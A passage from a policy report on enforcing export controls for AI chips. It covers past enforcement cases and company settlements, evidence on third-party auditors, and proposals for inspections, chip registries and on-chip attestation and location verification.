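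The agents also lacked technical training. GAO surveyed all 35 who had recently done checks, and 26 replied. More than three-quarters of the respondents had received no training in electronics, telecommunications or several other technologies that together accounted for 89% of the checks. About two-thirds nevertheless said it was easy to assess whether buyers of computers and machine tools were meeting their license conditions. They may have been thinking of simple conditions, such as where the machine had to be kept.

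Inspectors could check compliance more effectively when they were better prepared. In February 2003, government engineers spent a day learning about a set of chip-making tools before examining them in China, and determined that the company was following its conditions. Commerce introduced one-day technical training for agents later that year. It agreed with GAO's recommendations but thought the report overstated what post-shipment checks were meant to do.

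### How well the comparison fits AI chips

The older cases are most useful for judging what sellers know. A seller in 1996 had to rely on the customer's account to decide whether a computer would go to a civilian or a military user, much as a seller of AI servers does now. In both periods, sellers had similar reasons to accept a convenient answer, and a Hong Kong reseller could hide the same university from them. The 1998 notices show that a short government review can find problems that sellers miss, even without a visit. This supports the November 2026 requirement for licenses in countries such as Malaysia, although the agencies need enough staff to do more than read the buyer's statement.

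AI hardware controls cover far more machines than the earlier computer controls did. The law required Commerce to visit all of 390 computers in a year, and it failed to visit most of them. Megaspeed alone reportedly bought 136,000 chips, which would fill about 17,000 eight-chip servers. AI servers are usually in large data centers, so an officer can see thousands of them on one trip, but it is harder to establish that none are missing.

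AI servers are also easier to move and resell than machine tools. A 220-tonne milling machine needs foundations, specialists and a propeller factory, so it tends to stay where the buyer installs it. Investigators in the 1990s likewise found computers at the institutions that wanted to use them. Today's smugglers are often brokers who can load servers onto a truck, fly them to Hong Kong and sell them at a premium. A visit that finds the equipment in place is therefore weaker evidence that it will stay there for an AI server than it was for a machine tool.

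Technical progress weakened the computer controls, and it could weaken controls on AI hardware in the same way. In 1993 the government controlled computers as slow as 195 MTOPS. By February 2000 it had raised the license limit for civilian buyers in countries such as China and Russia to 20,000 MTOPS. GAO told the Senate that month that a buyer could also link ordinary, uncontrolled computers into a powerful system, so the speed of each machine was a poor measure of what the buyer could do. AI developers link chips in the same way. The November 2026 rule partly addresses this by counting linked data centers together, but it still relies on them to report their Chinese customers truthfully.

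The comparison between supercomputers and AI hardware is probably weakest on networks. In the early 2000s, a standard license condition could forbid a buyer to connect a computer to a wide-area network without permission. A cloud company can't accept that condition, because its customers reach its servers over the internet. The computer policy announced in 1995 also allowed the government to demand more intrusive safeguards, including inspections of a computer's logs and programs, or remote electronic monitoring. For rented AI servers, these would be more useful than a visit to confirm that the machines are in the building, but they would also expose every customer's private work.

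## Company settlements and Western chips in Russian weapons

Several established companies with lawyers and compliance departments have broken export rules since 2020. Their settlements with BIS are good evidence about self-certification, because the companies admitted the conduct and investigators could read their internal emails. The goods were chip-design tools, chip-making machines and hard drives, but the companies made the same kinds of judgment that sellers of AI servers make.

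### Cadence: a customer with two names

Between 2015 and 2020, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary made 56 sales and loans of chip-design tools, worth about $45.3 million, to a customer it called Central South CAD Center (CSCC). The name was an alias for the National University of Defense Technology. According to the *Order Relating to Cadence Design Systems* (2025) from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), BIS had put the university on the Entity List in February 2015 for using American parts in its TianHe supercomputers, which BIS believed China used in nuclear weapons work.

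Searching the Entity List for CSCC would have found nothing, because BIS did not add the name until June 2022, almost two years after Cadence dropped CSCC as a customer. Cadence's database gave CSCC's address as 54 Beiya Road, Changsha, which does not exist, but there is a 54 Deya Road on the university's campus.

The subsidiary's staff knew much more than the database showed. In May 2015 its head of sales warned colleagues to call the customer CSCC in English and to use the university's name only in Chinese characters, because the subject was "too sensitive." Staff wrote invitation letters for CSCC employees and gave the university as the employees' address. Technicians worked on the campus, and one called it a "military based campus."

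Some of this information reached senior managers outside China. In August 2016 the Asia-Pacific vice president told a more senior executive that CSCC made chips for TianHe, the program that had put the university on the Entity List. Cadence's subsidiary went on to sell CSCC more than $43 million of products. In April 2020 a credit manager reported that "there is literally nothing about them in English," and that a colleague had found nothing in Chinese either. The finance department treated this as a question of whether CSCC would pay its bills, and another $15.6 million of exports followed.

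Commissions may partly explain why employees stayed silent. According to the Department of Justice's *Plea Agreement* (2025), Cadence's account executive for CSCC may have earned almost half of their 2020 pay from sales to CSCC. For three more senior employees, the share was below 1.5%, so commissions are a weaker explanation for their conduct. Until 2019, Cadence had only one export control officer.

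Cadence sought signed assurances twice. In January 2019 it asked CSCC for a letter confirming that no prohibited user was involved, and it kept supplying CSCC for another 20 months. It discovered the problem only in mid-2020, when BIS tightened its rules on military users and Cadence's compliance staff reviewed their Chinese customers. The staff found no public record of CSCC, but Cadence's own files contained university email addresses and showed that the hardware was on the campus. Cadence ended the relationship that September.

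Cadence then agreed to transfer CSCC's contracts to Phytium, a Chinese chip designer. In October 2020 Phytium certified in writing that its products would not support military goods and that nobody employed by a listed party would use Cadence's tools. Cadence confirmed that Phytium was a separate legal company with real addresses, but relied on Phytium's signed certificate for the more important question of who would use the tools. A Cadence employee described CSCC and Phytium as "the same customer," and the contact person for both was a professor at the military university. BIS sent Cadence a subpoena in February 2021, and Cadence stopped dealing with Phytium the next month.

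### Applied Materials: a test that was not in the rules

Applied Materials knew who its customer was. It made ion implanters, machines that alter the electrical properties of silicon wafers, and sold them to SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker. On September 25, 2020, BIS told Applied that it needed a license to send SMIC this equipment. BIS added SMIC to the Entity List that December.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS)'s *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* (2026) describes a workaround that Applied had been discussing since the spring of 2020. Applied had built the equipment in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped it directly to China. Under the new "dual-build" process, it began building each machine in Gloucester after SMIC placed an order, then sent the unfinished machine and remaining parts to its South Korean subsidiary. The subsidiary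 finished and tested most of the equipment and shipped it to SMIC. The day after BIS's letter arrived, a managing director told staff to "go into hyper drive" on Korea.

Applied's trade compliance group had concluded that the machines did not need a US license because the work in Korea had "substantially transformed" them into foreign products. Customs officials use the substantial transformation test to decide where a product comes from, but it does not appear in the export regulations. BIS considered the machines still American because they were begun in Massachusetts and completed almost entirely with parts shipped from there.

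Applied's software automatically blocked shipments to SMIC, a restricted customer. Staff overrode the block by hand if a machine met the criteria on the company's "substantial transformation" checklist. These overrides relied on Applied's mistaken legal conclusion, so correctly identifying SMIC did not prevent the shipments. Applied made 54 shipments this way between March 2021 and June 2022 and attempted two others. Together they were worth about $126 million.

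BIS accepted that Applied had misunderstood the law. But Applied had a strong reason to prefer its reading of the law, since it believed that losing SMIC would cost it more than $1 billion a year. It was applying for licenses to ship the same kind of equipment from Massachusetts while it sent machines through Korea without licenses. A company can ask BIS for an advisory opinion on a doubtful plan, but it may prefer not to if it expects an unwelcome answer.

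Applied disclosed in October 2022 that federal prosecutors in Massachusetts had subpoenaed its records on shipments to China. Reuters reported the Korean route a year later, according to Export Compliance Daily's *DOJ Probing Applied Materials' Exports to China, Company Says* (2023). After the February 2026 settlement, Freifeld and Ward of Reuters reported the company as saying that the Justice Department and the Securities and Exchange Commission had closed their related investigations. BIS said the compliance employees and senior executives responsible had left the company.

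Smaller companies have made simpler mistakes about the same customer. Coastal PVA Technology, a Californian maker of brushes used in chip factories, had no formal export compliance procedures when it supplied SMIC. A senior executive told BIS that Coastal had not known the sales were prohibited, according to Kharon (2026), which sells compliance data. If so, Coastal might have signed a false certificate in good faith.

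### Seagate: a public disagreement about the law

Seagate openly sold hard drives to Huawei, the Chinese technology company. In August 2020, BIS extended its controls on Huawei to certain products made outside the United States, if the factory or a major piece of its equipment was the direct product of specified American technology. On September 14, Seagate's chief financial officer told an investor conference, "we don't think we need to have a specific license."

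Seagate had good reason to doubt this. Its only two competitors, Toshiba and Western Digital, stopped supplying Huawei, and so did five leading makers of the chips inside hard drives. In a 2021 report, Republican staff of the Senate Commerce Committee also pointed out that Seagate itself had warned in a financial filing that regulators might not accept its interpretation of the rules.

BIS later said that Seagate had considered only the last stage of its manufacturing when it should have examined the whole process. International Trade Insights' *BIS Levies Record Penalty for Export Control Violations Related to Huawei Shipments* (2023) reports that BIS found controlled equipment to be "essential" to Seagate's plants. According to Export Compliance Daily, Seagate was still telling BIS in October 2022 that its drives were outside US export rules, but it admitted the conduct when it settled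 six months later.

These sales were visible without an investigation. In February 2021 Deutsche Bank attributed a rise in Seagate's market share to its continued shipments to Huawei, and the press reported a government investigation the next month. When Senate staff asked BIS in June how it interpreted the rule, BIS would not say whether any drive maker had applied for a license, and noted that compliance investigations could take up to five years. The staff blamed Seagate for breaking the rule and BIS for failing to clarify it.

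The sales continued until late September 2021. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Imposes $300 Million Penalty Against Seagate Technology LLC* (2023) reports that they totaled 7.4 million drives worth about $1.1 billion. The penalty was more than twice BIS's estimate of Seagate's profit on the sales, but only about a quarter of their value.

| Company | Value of goods | Total penalties | Penalties as a multiple of value | Time from first charged violation to settlement |
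|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cadence | $45 million | more than $140 million | 3.1 | almost 10 years |
| Applied Materials | $126 million | $252.5 million | 2.0 | about 5 years |
| Seagate | $1.1 billion | $300 million | 0.27 | almost 3 years |

Seagate's fine of about twice its profit would deter only a company that thought it was more likely than not to be caught. A fine at the legal maximum of about $2.2 billion would have made the gamble much less attractive.

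BIS also ordered all three companies to carry out audits. Cadence and Applied must each conduct two internal audits and send BIS the results. Applied must also send BIS annual certifications about its audits. BIS is therefore relying again on companies to review themselves, although Applied could lose its export privileges for three years if it doesn't complete its audits.

### TSMC and the chips found in Huawei processors

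TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced chips, relied on a customer's description of its order. In October 2024 the research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC. TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020 because of US controls. TSMC notified the US government and suspended shipments to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer whose order matched the chip. Sophgo denied any direct or indirect business relationship with Huawei.

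AI policy analyst Lennart Heim estimated that TSMC made almost three million chips matching the design Sophgo ordered, and that most probably went to Huawei. If so, the loss was much larger than in any single server-smuggling case, although each chip is much less powerful than a recent Nvidia chip.

A foundry has better evidence than most sellers because it needs the customer's design files to make the chip. TSMC could have counted the transistors and asked why Sophgo needed such a large processor. It had also made Huawei's original Ascend 910, so it could have compared the two designs. But a design does not show who will receive the finished chip, and a foundry that makes thousands of products would have to deliberately look for such similarities.

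The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put Sophgo on the Entity List in January 2025. That April, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. BIS had imposed no penalty that large by the spring of 2026, when its annual report described Applied Materials' $252 million fine as its second-largest stand-alone penalty ever, behind Seagate's. TSMC is not among the report's landmark cases.

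Under the January 2025 due-diligence rule, a foundry can no longer rely on the customer's description of an advanced chip. The rule presumes that the chip is controlled. Unless the designer is approved, the main way to overcome that presumption is for the foundry, or a packaging company on a BIS-approved list, to confirm that the finished package has fewer than 30 billion transistors. The check covers the whole package because a designer could split a large processor into several smaller chips, each of which looks harmless at the foundry. The packager sees how many chips go into the package and whether it includes high-bandwidth memory, which AI processors need.

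Under this system, BIS still relies on companies' statements, including foundries' reports on designers with temporary authorization, but the packager bases its statement on a chip it has handled. A front company can invent a harmless use for a chip much more easily than it can hide from the packager that the chip has 50 billion transistors.

### Western parts in Russian weapons

Chipmakers face a harder problem when their products pass through several resellers. The United States restricted technology exports to Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, but investigators kept finding American chips in Russian missiles and drones. *The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine* (2024), from the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, draws on studies of components from captured weapons by the Royal United Services Institute in London and Conflict Armament Research,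 and on research into weapons parts and trade data by the KSE Institute in Kyiv. The three organizations' reports repeatedly named AMD, Analog Devices, Intel and Texas Instruments as the companies whose parts appeared most often.

A company's chip can end up in a missile without the company having broken the law. The chip may have left the factory before the controls began, or passed through distributors that lied to one another. Trade data is more useful for judging whether the controls worked. Russia's imports of the most important battlefield goods fell at first but had largely returned to their prewar level by the end of 2023, according to the KSE Institute. Much of the trade went through companies in places such as Hong Kong, Turkey, Kazakhstan and the United Arab Emirates.

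The subcommittee's Democratic staff asked the four chipmakers for their export records and found that sales to countries known for this transshipment had risen substantially since the war began. In a first report in September 2024, the staff called chipmakers' compliance efforts "abjectly lacking." In December they criticized BIS for leaving companies to decide how to comply. BIS did not require a chipmaker's compliance program to include any particular step, such as tracing parts recovered from weapons or auditing distributors. It also did not require anyone outside the company to review the program.

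The staff recommended making outside reviews and specific compliance measures mandatory. They also wanted BIS to charge companies with "knowing" violations when they fail to investigate strong signs of diversion. BIS did this in the Cadence case the following year, but it did not allege knowledge in its charges against Applied.

### Whether due diligence reduced the flow

Starting in 2022, BIS published several sets of warning signs that goods might end up in Russia, and it added many suspected suppliers to the Entity List. The recovery in imports suggests that these measures had no large lasting effect on supply. They may still have had some effect, because Russia's wartime demand for parts was probably higher than before, and imports might have grown much more without the measures.

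Trade values alone don't show how much of the recovery in imports came from larger quantities and how much from higher prices. Russian buyers have probably paid more for each part, because each extra middleman takes a profit. If the value of imports returned to its old level while prices rose by 50%, Russia would have received a third fewer goods.

Even a large increase in chip prices might do little to limit weapons production. Suppose a missile costs $1 million and contains 100 foreign chips. If the price of each chip rises from $5 to $15, the missile costs only $1,000 (0.1%) more. AI developers are much more sensitive to chip prices because servers are one of their largest expenses. If smuggling doubles the price, a developer with a fixed server budget gets half as much computing power. Due diligence that raises prices without stopping smuggling could therefore slow a Chinese AI developer,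 even if it barely affects a Russian missile factory.

### How far the tracing argument applies to AI servers

Chipmakers reply that they cannot trace cheap parts that distributors sell in huge numbers. A $5 chip can pass through several traders, and buyers can also take such chips out of household appliances. If tracing each chip took $500 of staff time, that would be 100 times the chip's price.

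That is a reasonable argument against tracking every part, but a company should still watch its total sales. If a distributor in a small country triples its orders soon after sanctions begin, the chipmaker can see the change in its own records and ask for an explanation. The Senate staff found the increases in exports by examining similar records. Chipmakers can also require distributors to keep resale records and can audit a sample of them.

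Distributors may not always say who their customers are. An export-controls lawyer told Kharon that sellers could until recently require Chinese distributors to disclose their customers' full names, but that this had become harder since Beijing told companies to ignore some US sanctions. A seller can refuse to supply distributors that won't name their customers, though it may lose sales to less careful competitors.

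The argument is much weaker for a $500,000 AI server, because the same $500 of tracing work would be 0.1% of its price. A company selling $1 billion of $5 chips has 200 million items to follow, while one selling $1 billion of these servers has 2,000. Servers are also easier to trace because they have serial numbers, they use a lot of electricity, and many owners want repairs and software updates. Gigabyte needed only a few days to match the rack in Shanghai to its original buyer.

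Server makers can therefore do far more than record the first sale. They could require buyers to report resales and to confirm each machine's location before receiving spare parts. These measures would not stop secret resales, and a smuggler could still lie about a server's location. But Nvidia's undercount of 50,000 chips sold to Megaspeed was a failure to combine records that its hardware partners already had, which is a different problem from tracing a $5 chip through a street market.

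The chipmakers' argument will apply more often as AI hardware ages. When data centers replace their servers, brokers can sell the old chips and boards separately. A used chip may be worth a few thousand dollars, have no service contract and have had several owners. The original manufacturer would know much less about it and have less power over whoever has it.

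## Independent audits: field experiments and proposals

Even if server makers tracked every resale, BIS would still rely on records that companies keep about themselves. An audit by a third party, neither the certifying company nor the government, could provide independent evidence. But it could be of little use if the auditor wants to please the audited company, as the "friendly" auditor in the Super Micro case allegedly did.

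### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on whether outside auditors report truthfully comes from the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state has required many polluting plants to hire an auditor, who visits three times a year and reports pollution readings to the regulator. The rules looked strict, since audit teams had to renew their certification every two years, an audit firm could not inspect the same plant more than three years in a row, and an auditor caught filing false reports could lose its certificate.

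But the plants chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking proper measurements at a textile plant, the most common type, would have cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were evidently making up their readings.

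The researchers worked with the regulator to test a different system on 473 plants in 2009 and 2010. They randomly chose 240 plants to continue as before. For the other 233, they made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- They paid auditors from a central fund, at a fixed rate of 45,000 rupees.
- They sent engineering colleges on unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the auditors' readings.
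- In the second year, they paid auditors more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

The colleges also rechecked some of the plants under the old system, so the researchers could compare auditors' honesty in the two groups.

| Result | Plant chose and paid the auditor | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings falsely reported as within the limit | 29% | 5% |
| Airborne-particle readings that auditors put just below the limit | 73% | 39% |
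| Airborne-particle readings that were just below the limit when rechecked | 19% | 14% |

Under the old system, about 44% of readings were really over the limit. If auditors never failed a clean plant, they passed about 65% of the violations under the old system and 14% under the new one. If auditors of AI chips were equally reliable and a buyer had a 10% chance of being a diverter, passing the old kind of audit would reduce that chance to about 7%, and passing the new kind to about 1.5%.

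Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported higher pollution at the plants in the new system. This suggests that the improvement came from better incentives rather than more honest firms. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them as a package. But reported pollution rose sharply when the accuracy bonus began, and auditors whose work had recently been rechecked also became more accurate at plants under the old system.

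Plants in the new system cut their pollution by 28%, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, published by J-PAL, the researchers' own network. The dirtiest plants made most of the reductions, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. Duflo and colleagues attribute this to the regulator saving its harshest penalties for the worst polluters. It was willing to use them, having cut off utilities at about a tenth of the plants in the year before the study. Honest audits would probably change chip buyers' behavior much less if BIS took as long to act on bad results as it did after its Russia-related checks.

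In 2015 Gujarat adopted random assignment across the state. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditor chooses who inspects which plant.

Bribery would be a harder problem for audits of AI chips than for the Gujarat audits, where the accuracy bonus was worth at most 17,500 rupees ($350) per audit. A smuggler with a $100 million order could offer an auditor far more than that to lie. But servers are easier to recheck than pollution, which can vary from day to day. If an auditor reports 2,000 servers and a second inspector finds 1,500 a week later, the owner has to explain where the other 500 went.

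### Audits of factory suppliers

Large companies also send auditors to the factories that supply them, mainly to check working conditions. These audits can miss serious dangers. In 2012, auditors certified a factory in Pakistan a few weeks before a fire there killed hundreds of workers, some of them trapped by locked emergency exits.

*Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analyzed almost 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers by one large auditing company. Auditors reported 8% fewer violations when the supplier or its agent paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and 4% fewer when someone on the team had audited the same supplier before. Teams reported about one more violation, compared with an average of 6.5 per audit, when their most highly trained member had taken seven extra courses.

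The study was observational, and the true number of violations is unknown because nobody rechecked the factories. The researchers did compare audits of the same supplier over time, which rules out that suppliers who paid for their own audits ran better factories. The 8% difference is small compared with the result in Gujarat. The two studies measured different things, but together they suggest that changing who pays may achieve little unless someone also assigns the auditors and rechecks their work.

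Unannounced audits found only slightly more violations than announced ones, and the difference could have been due to chance, which is a reason not to expect too much from surprise visits. But surprise may matter more for AI hardware, because a smuggler can use the few weeks' notice that suppliers usually get to prepare dummy servers, while a factory can't easily fix low wages or a badly designed building in that time.

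### Accredited auditors for AI chips

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald and Onni Aarne propose that BIS accredit export auditors, which it does not yet do. Importers would have to hire an accredited firm, such as a large accounting or product-inspection company. BIS could make this a condition of a license or offer an exemption from licensing to importers who agree to it. Auditors would visit data centers at random, compare the number of servers with the expected number and examine a few machines closely. BIS would approve each auditor's plan and could penalize an auditor who didn't carry it out.

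Aarne and Grunewald estimate that 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting the diversion of a random chip within six months. They put the cost at about $2.5 million a year, or $2.50 per chip, about 0.005% of the purchase price. BIS would need 6 to 14 staff to run the program.

They describe the cost as an upper bound because auditors would look for cheaper methods. It seems low for an upper bound, since 840 inspections a year would leave about $3,000 for each, to cover travel and a specialist's time in a building that may hold thousands of servers. But even at $30,000 per inspection, auditing would cost $25 per chip, or 0.05% of the price. The estimate is also based on auditors visiting large sites more often than small ones, so a smuggler might respond by spreading purchases among many small buyers.

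A more serious problem is that the importer would choose and pay the auditor, as the plants did in Gujarat. Accreditation and the threat of losing it did not keep those auditors honest. Price competition, which Aarne and Grunewald hope will make auditing efficient, had pushed fees in Gujarat below the cost of doing the audits.

BIS could avoid this by assigning auditors itself, charging importers a fixed fee, and sending its own officers to repeat a fifth of the inspections. If there were three million chips to monitor abroad, auditors would make about 2,500 visits a year and BIS officers about 500. Those 500 visits would equal more than a quarter of the checks BIS now does for all goods, so BIS would need many of the extra officers it has requested.

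### A registry of chips and owners

An auditor needs a reliable list of the machines that should be in the building. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that sellers of high-end chips apply for licenses that identify the chips, their recipient and any planned transfers. Officials would also have to verify that owners had scrapped the chips they declared obsolete, which would make it harder to sell used chips secretly. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) would start further up the supply chain by having important chip producers register their facilities with a central verifier.

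Avellar and Grunewald want BIS to keep a central registry of serial numbers and owners. BIS already requires inventory logs and twice-yearly reports from data centers in its validated end-user program, but its general record-keeping rules don't require other buyers to keep such logs. If server makers had reported their sales to a registry, BIS could have noticed that Nvidia's count for Megaspeed was 50,000 chips too low. The registry would be less reliable for chips resold abroad, because it would depend on reports from foreign resellers, some of whom would have a reason not to file them.

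BIS could also use the registry to check chips without site visits. Avellar and Grunewald propose that it pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate. Staff there would confirm each chip's identity and return it. BIS could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime.

Avellar and Grunewald expect this to cause little disruption, because data centers already replace faulty chips. In one study of 1,056 A100 and H100 chips, the operator replaced about 0.45% a year. At that rate, a data center with 16,000 chips would replace 72 a year. If 5% of its chips were missing, BIS would have to request 59 to have a 95% chance of asking for at least one missing chip. A single round of requests would nearly double the usual annual number of replacements. That is more than they suggest, but still a small burden for a site that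 size. Removing a chip may be harder in newer systems in which dozens of chips work as one machine.

The short deadline is meant to prevent an owner from retrieving a chip from China in time. A flight from Shenzhen to Kuala Lumpur takes only a few hours, so the deadline alone would not stop a smuggler who still controlled the chip. A smuggler who had sold the chip to a stranger would find it much harder to get it back.

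### Audits of customer checks and cloud use

Auditors could also review a seller's know-your-customer checks. Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, an accredited auditor would report who owns each large customer, where it will use the chips, whether it appears on any restricted list, and how the seller resolved any red flags. BIS software would compare these reports with licenses and shipping records to find customers without a report, and BIS officers would read the high-risk reports. Avellar and Grunewald don't estimate the cost.

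An auditor may check only whether the seller collected the right forms. *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024), an article on auditing export compliance, warns that end-use certificates are essentially "self-representations" and that auditors need other evidence to corroborate them. At Cadence, an auditor who sampled the company's emails or tried to visit the customer's address would have learned much more than one who read only the customer file.

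For cloud companies, Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing each customer receives. The auditor would compare the company's records of which machines it assigned to each customer with its billing and usage data. They designed these audits before the November 2026 rule made such checks urgent. To check compliance with the rule's limit, an auditor would need to know how many chips Chinese customers could use at the same time, as well as how much computing they did over a year.

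They also suggest that cloud companies share information about customers, as banks do to detect fraud. This could reveal a developer that splits its rentals between two companies to stay below the limit at each, although an auditor would still have to find out who controlled each account.

### How many servers an inspector has to check

Suppose a data center has bought 2,000 AI servers and secretly sold 100 of them, or 5%. An inspector picks servers at random from the purchase records and asks to see each one. The chance that the first is there is 1,900 in 2,000. If it is, the chance that the second is there is 1,899 in 1,999, and so on. The chance of finding nothing wrong after checking *n* servers is the product of *n* such fractions:

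(1,900 / 2,000) × (1,899 / 1,999) × (1,898 / 1,998) × …

The inspector has to check 58 servers, less than 3% of the total, for a 95% chance of finding at least one missing.

The number of servers the inspector must check depends very little on the size of the data center. With 20,000 servers and 5% missing, the inspector would need to check 59. The share missing has a much larger effect. If only 20 of the 2,000 servers were missing, the inspector would need to check 277, and if only one were missing, the inspector would need to check 1,900.

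The calculation holds only if the inspector can recognize a missing server. If the owner has replaced the 100 servers with dummies carrying the original serial-number stickers, and the inspector reads only the stickers, all 58 in the sample will pass. Checking the stickers on all 2,000 wouldn't help, because the dummies would still pass.

If the inspector had a 10% chance of spotting each dummy, checking 58 servers would uncover the fraud only about 25% of the time. A 95% chance of uncovering it would require checking nearly 600 servers. Even that is optimistic, since the dummies probably all look alike, and an inspector who accepts the first one is likely to accept the rest.

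The inspector therefore has to test the machine itself. Avellar and Grunewald suggest using serial numbers to screen servers, then confirming a chip's identity by powering it up and asking it for a cryptographically signed message. A careful inspection might go like this:

1. Confirm the identity of the staff who are present. According to the indictment, one of the Super Micro defendants posed as an assistant from the local law firm during an inspection.
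2. Choose the servers after arriving, from a list supplied by the manufacturer.
3. Look for signs that someone has moved the labels, and open the case.
4. Disconnect the server from outside networks and switch it on. Otherwise a dummy could pass the inspector's request to a real server in another country and relay its answer.
5. Send the chips a new random number to sign, so that an old recording won't work, and compare their identities with the manufacturer's records.

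This would also catch an owner who borrowed real servers for the day, because the borrowed chips would have the wrong identities. But at half an hour per server, testing 58 servers would take one inspector 29 hours, or nearly four working days. The data center would also have to interrupt customers' work on running servers, and servers still in their boxes would need power and cooling before anyone could test them.

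### What companies have agreed to so far

Nvidia, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX have agreed with the White House to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies will also form internal teams by then to monitor the safety of their AI models. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for technical safety controls, and they aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance. The pledges are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

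None of these commitments mentions chip exports. Nvidia's auditor could complete a review of model safety without reading an end-use statement or visiting a customer's data center. Nvidia could also ask the same firm to examine its export sales, but Nvidia would then be choosing its own auditor, as Megaspeed did for its chip census.

BIS's January 2026 rule on chips for China requires outside testing before export, but not an outside audit of the data center that receives the chips.

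As part of Pax Silica, a US-led partnership on AI supply chains, the Emirati AI company G42 is developing what it calls an assurance framework for data centers that use American chips. Avellar and Grunewald write that the framework is meant to make the use of computing power more transparent. Its value as evidence will depend on whether someone outside G42 chooses the inspectors and whether those inspectors report problems directly to the US government. If G42 controls both the choice of inspectors and the reporting, the framework will be a detailed form of self-certification.

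### Access, secrecy and numbers of inspectors

A private auditor may be able to enter places that American officials can't, because a seller can write inspection rights into the sales contract. The seller can stop supplying a buyer that refuses an inspection, though that threat does little to deter a shell company that needs only one shipment.

Governments may still object to inspectors who report to Washington. In the late 1990s, China allowed almost no visits to American supercomputers in the country, and it could forbid private inspections too. BIS could respond by refusing licenses for places where auditors can't work. Malaysia has more reason to cooperate, since it recently asked the United States for the names of companies importing advanced Nvidia chips, and a shared registry would help its own officials. Accredited local firms could do some inspections, although BIS would have to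 recheck their work in case local companies put pressure on them.

The objection about trade secrets is stronger for some audits than for others. An inspector who confirms a server's identity doesn't need to see the customer's data or AI model. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* suggests that inspectors could install their own cameras in data centers, which should focus on the chips. An audit of cloud use is more intrusive, because the auditor has to see customer names, bills and usage. A data center could reasonably demand that the auditor give BIS only the totals and any suspected violations.

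There are also too few inspectors. Aarne and Grunewald report that BIS has one export control officer for all of Southeast Asia and Australasia. Private firms could hire more people, but the supplier audits suggest that these inspectors would need good training to find problems.

Video inspections would need less travel than site visits. Avellar and Grunewald describe a version in which the auditor tells staff where to take the camera, which rack to open and what code to hold up, so that staff can't rely on a recording. They rate this as less effective than a visit because AI can now produce convincing fake video in real time. Video inspections would probably be most useful for low-risk sites between visits.

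Even with enough inspectors, an audit program can miss buyers who never enter it. The International Atomic Energy Agency once relied heavily on inspecting particular nuclear facilities and failed to detect Iraq's secret weapons program in the late 1980s and early 1990s. It later began using a much wider range of information about each country. Chip auditors could likewise miss a smuggler like Hsu, whose first order was a domestic sale on paper and so had no importer to hire an auditor.

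## Verification built into the chip: designs, tests and objections

Auditors can visit a data center only occasionally, and a smuggler can prepare for their visits. On-chip verification uses functions in the chip or its firmware (the basic software that controls it) to produce evidence of the chip's identity, location or use. A manufacturer or government could collect this evidence every day without sending anyone abroad. Nvidia's newer chips can already prove their identity and give a rough location, but methods for showing what a chip is doing are mostly still research proposals.

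### How a chip proves its identity

The manufacturer stores a different secret number, called a private key, in each chip and records a matching public key. The chip signs messages with its private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature is much harder to fake than a serial-number sticker, and it shows which chip signed the message as long as nobody has copied the private key.

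A genuine chip could still give false answers if its owner altered the firmware. Secure boot is meant to prevent this. When the chip starts, a small permanent program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next piece of firmware before running it. That piece checks the one after it, and the chip stops loading if a signature is wrong.

The chip also has to reject old versions of its firmware, which have valid signatures but may contain known flaws. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that Nvidia's H100 appears to have this "rollback" protection, but that it is probably not secure enough and that fixing it could require new chips.

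Remote attestation builds on both features. It is a cryptographically signed message from a chip that proves its identity and software state to a distant party. Nvidia describes how this works in Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data centers:

1. A program on the server asks the chip for measurements of its firmware and settings.
2. The chip signs the measurements.
3. The program sends them to Nvidia over a secure connection.
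4. Nvidia compares them with the values it recorded when it built the firmware, and returns a pass or a fail.

*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) gives the standard names for the parties. The chip is the "attester," the "verifier" checks the chip's evidence, and the "relying party" acts on the result. In Fleet Intelligence, Nvidia is the verifier and the data center is the relying party. BIS has no role, so it would have to get the results from Nvidia or the data center, or run its own checks.

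### Locating a chip by timing

Attestation doesn't show where a chip is. GPS doesn't help much, because its signals are easy to fake and too weak to get through data-center walls, according to Transformer's 2025 article *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. Researchers have instead proposed using trusted "landmark" servers in known places. A landmark sends the chip a new random number, the chip signs it and sends it back, and the landmark measures how long the reply takes.

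Light in optical fiber covers about 200 km per millisecond. If the reply arrives after 4 milliseconds, the signal can have traveled at most 800 km there and back, so the chip is within 400 km of the landmark. In general:

maximum distance in km = 100 × round-trip time in milliseconds

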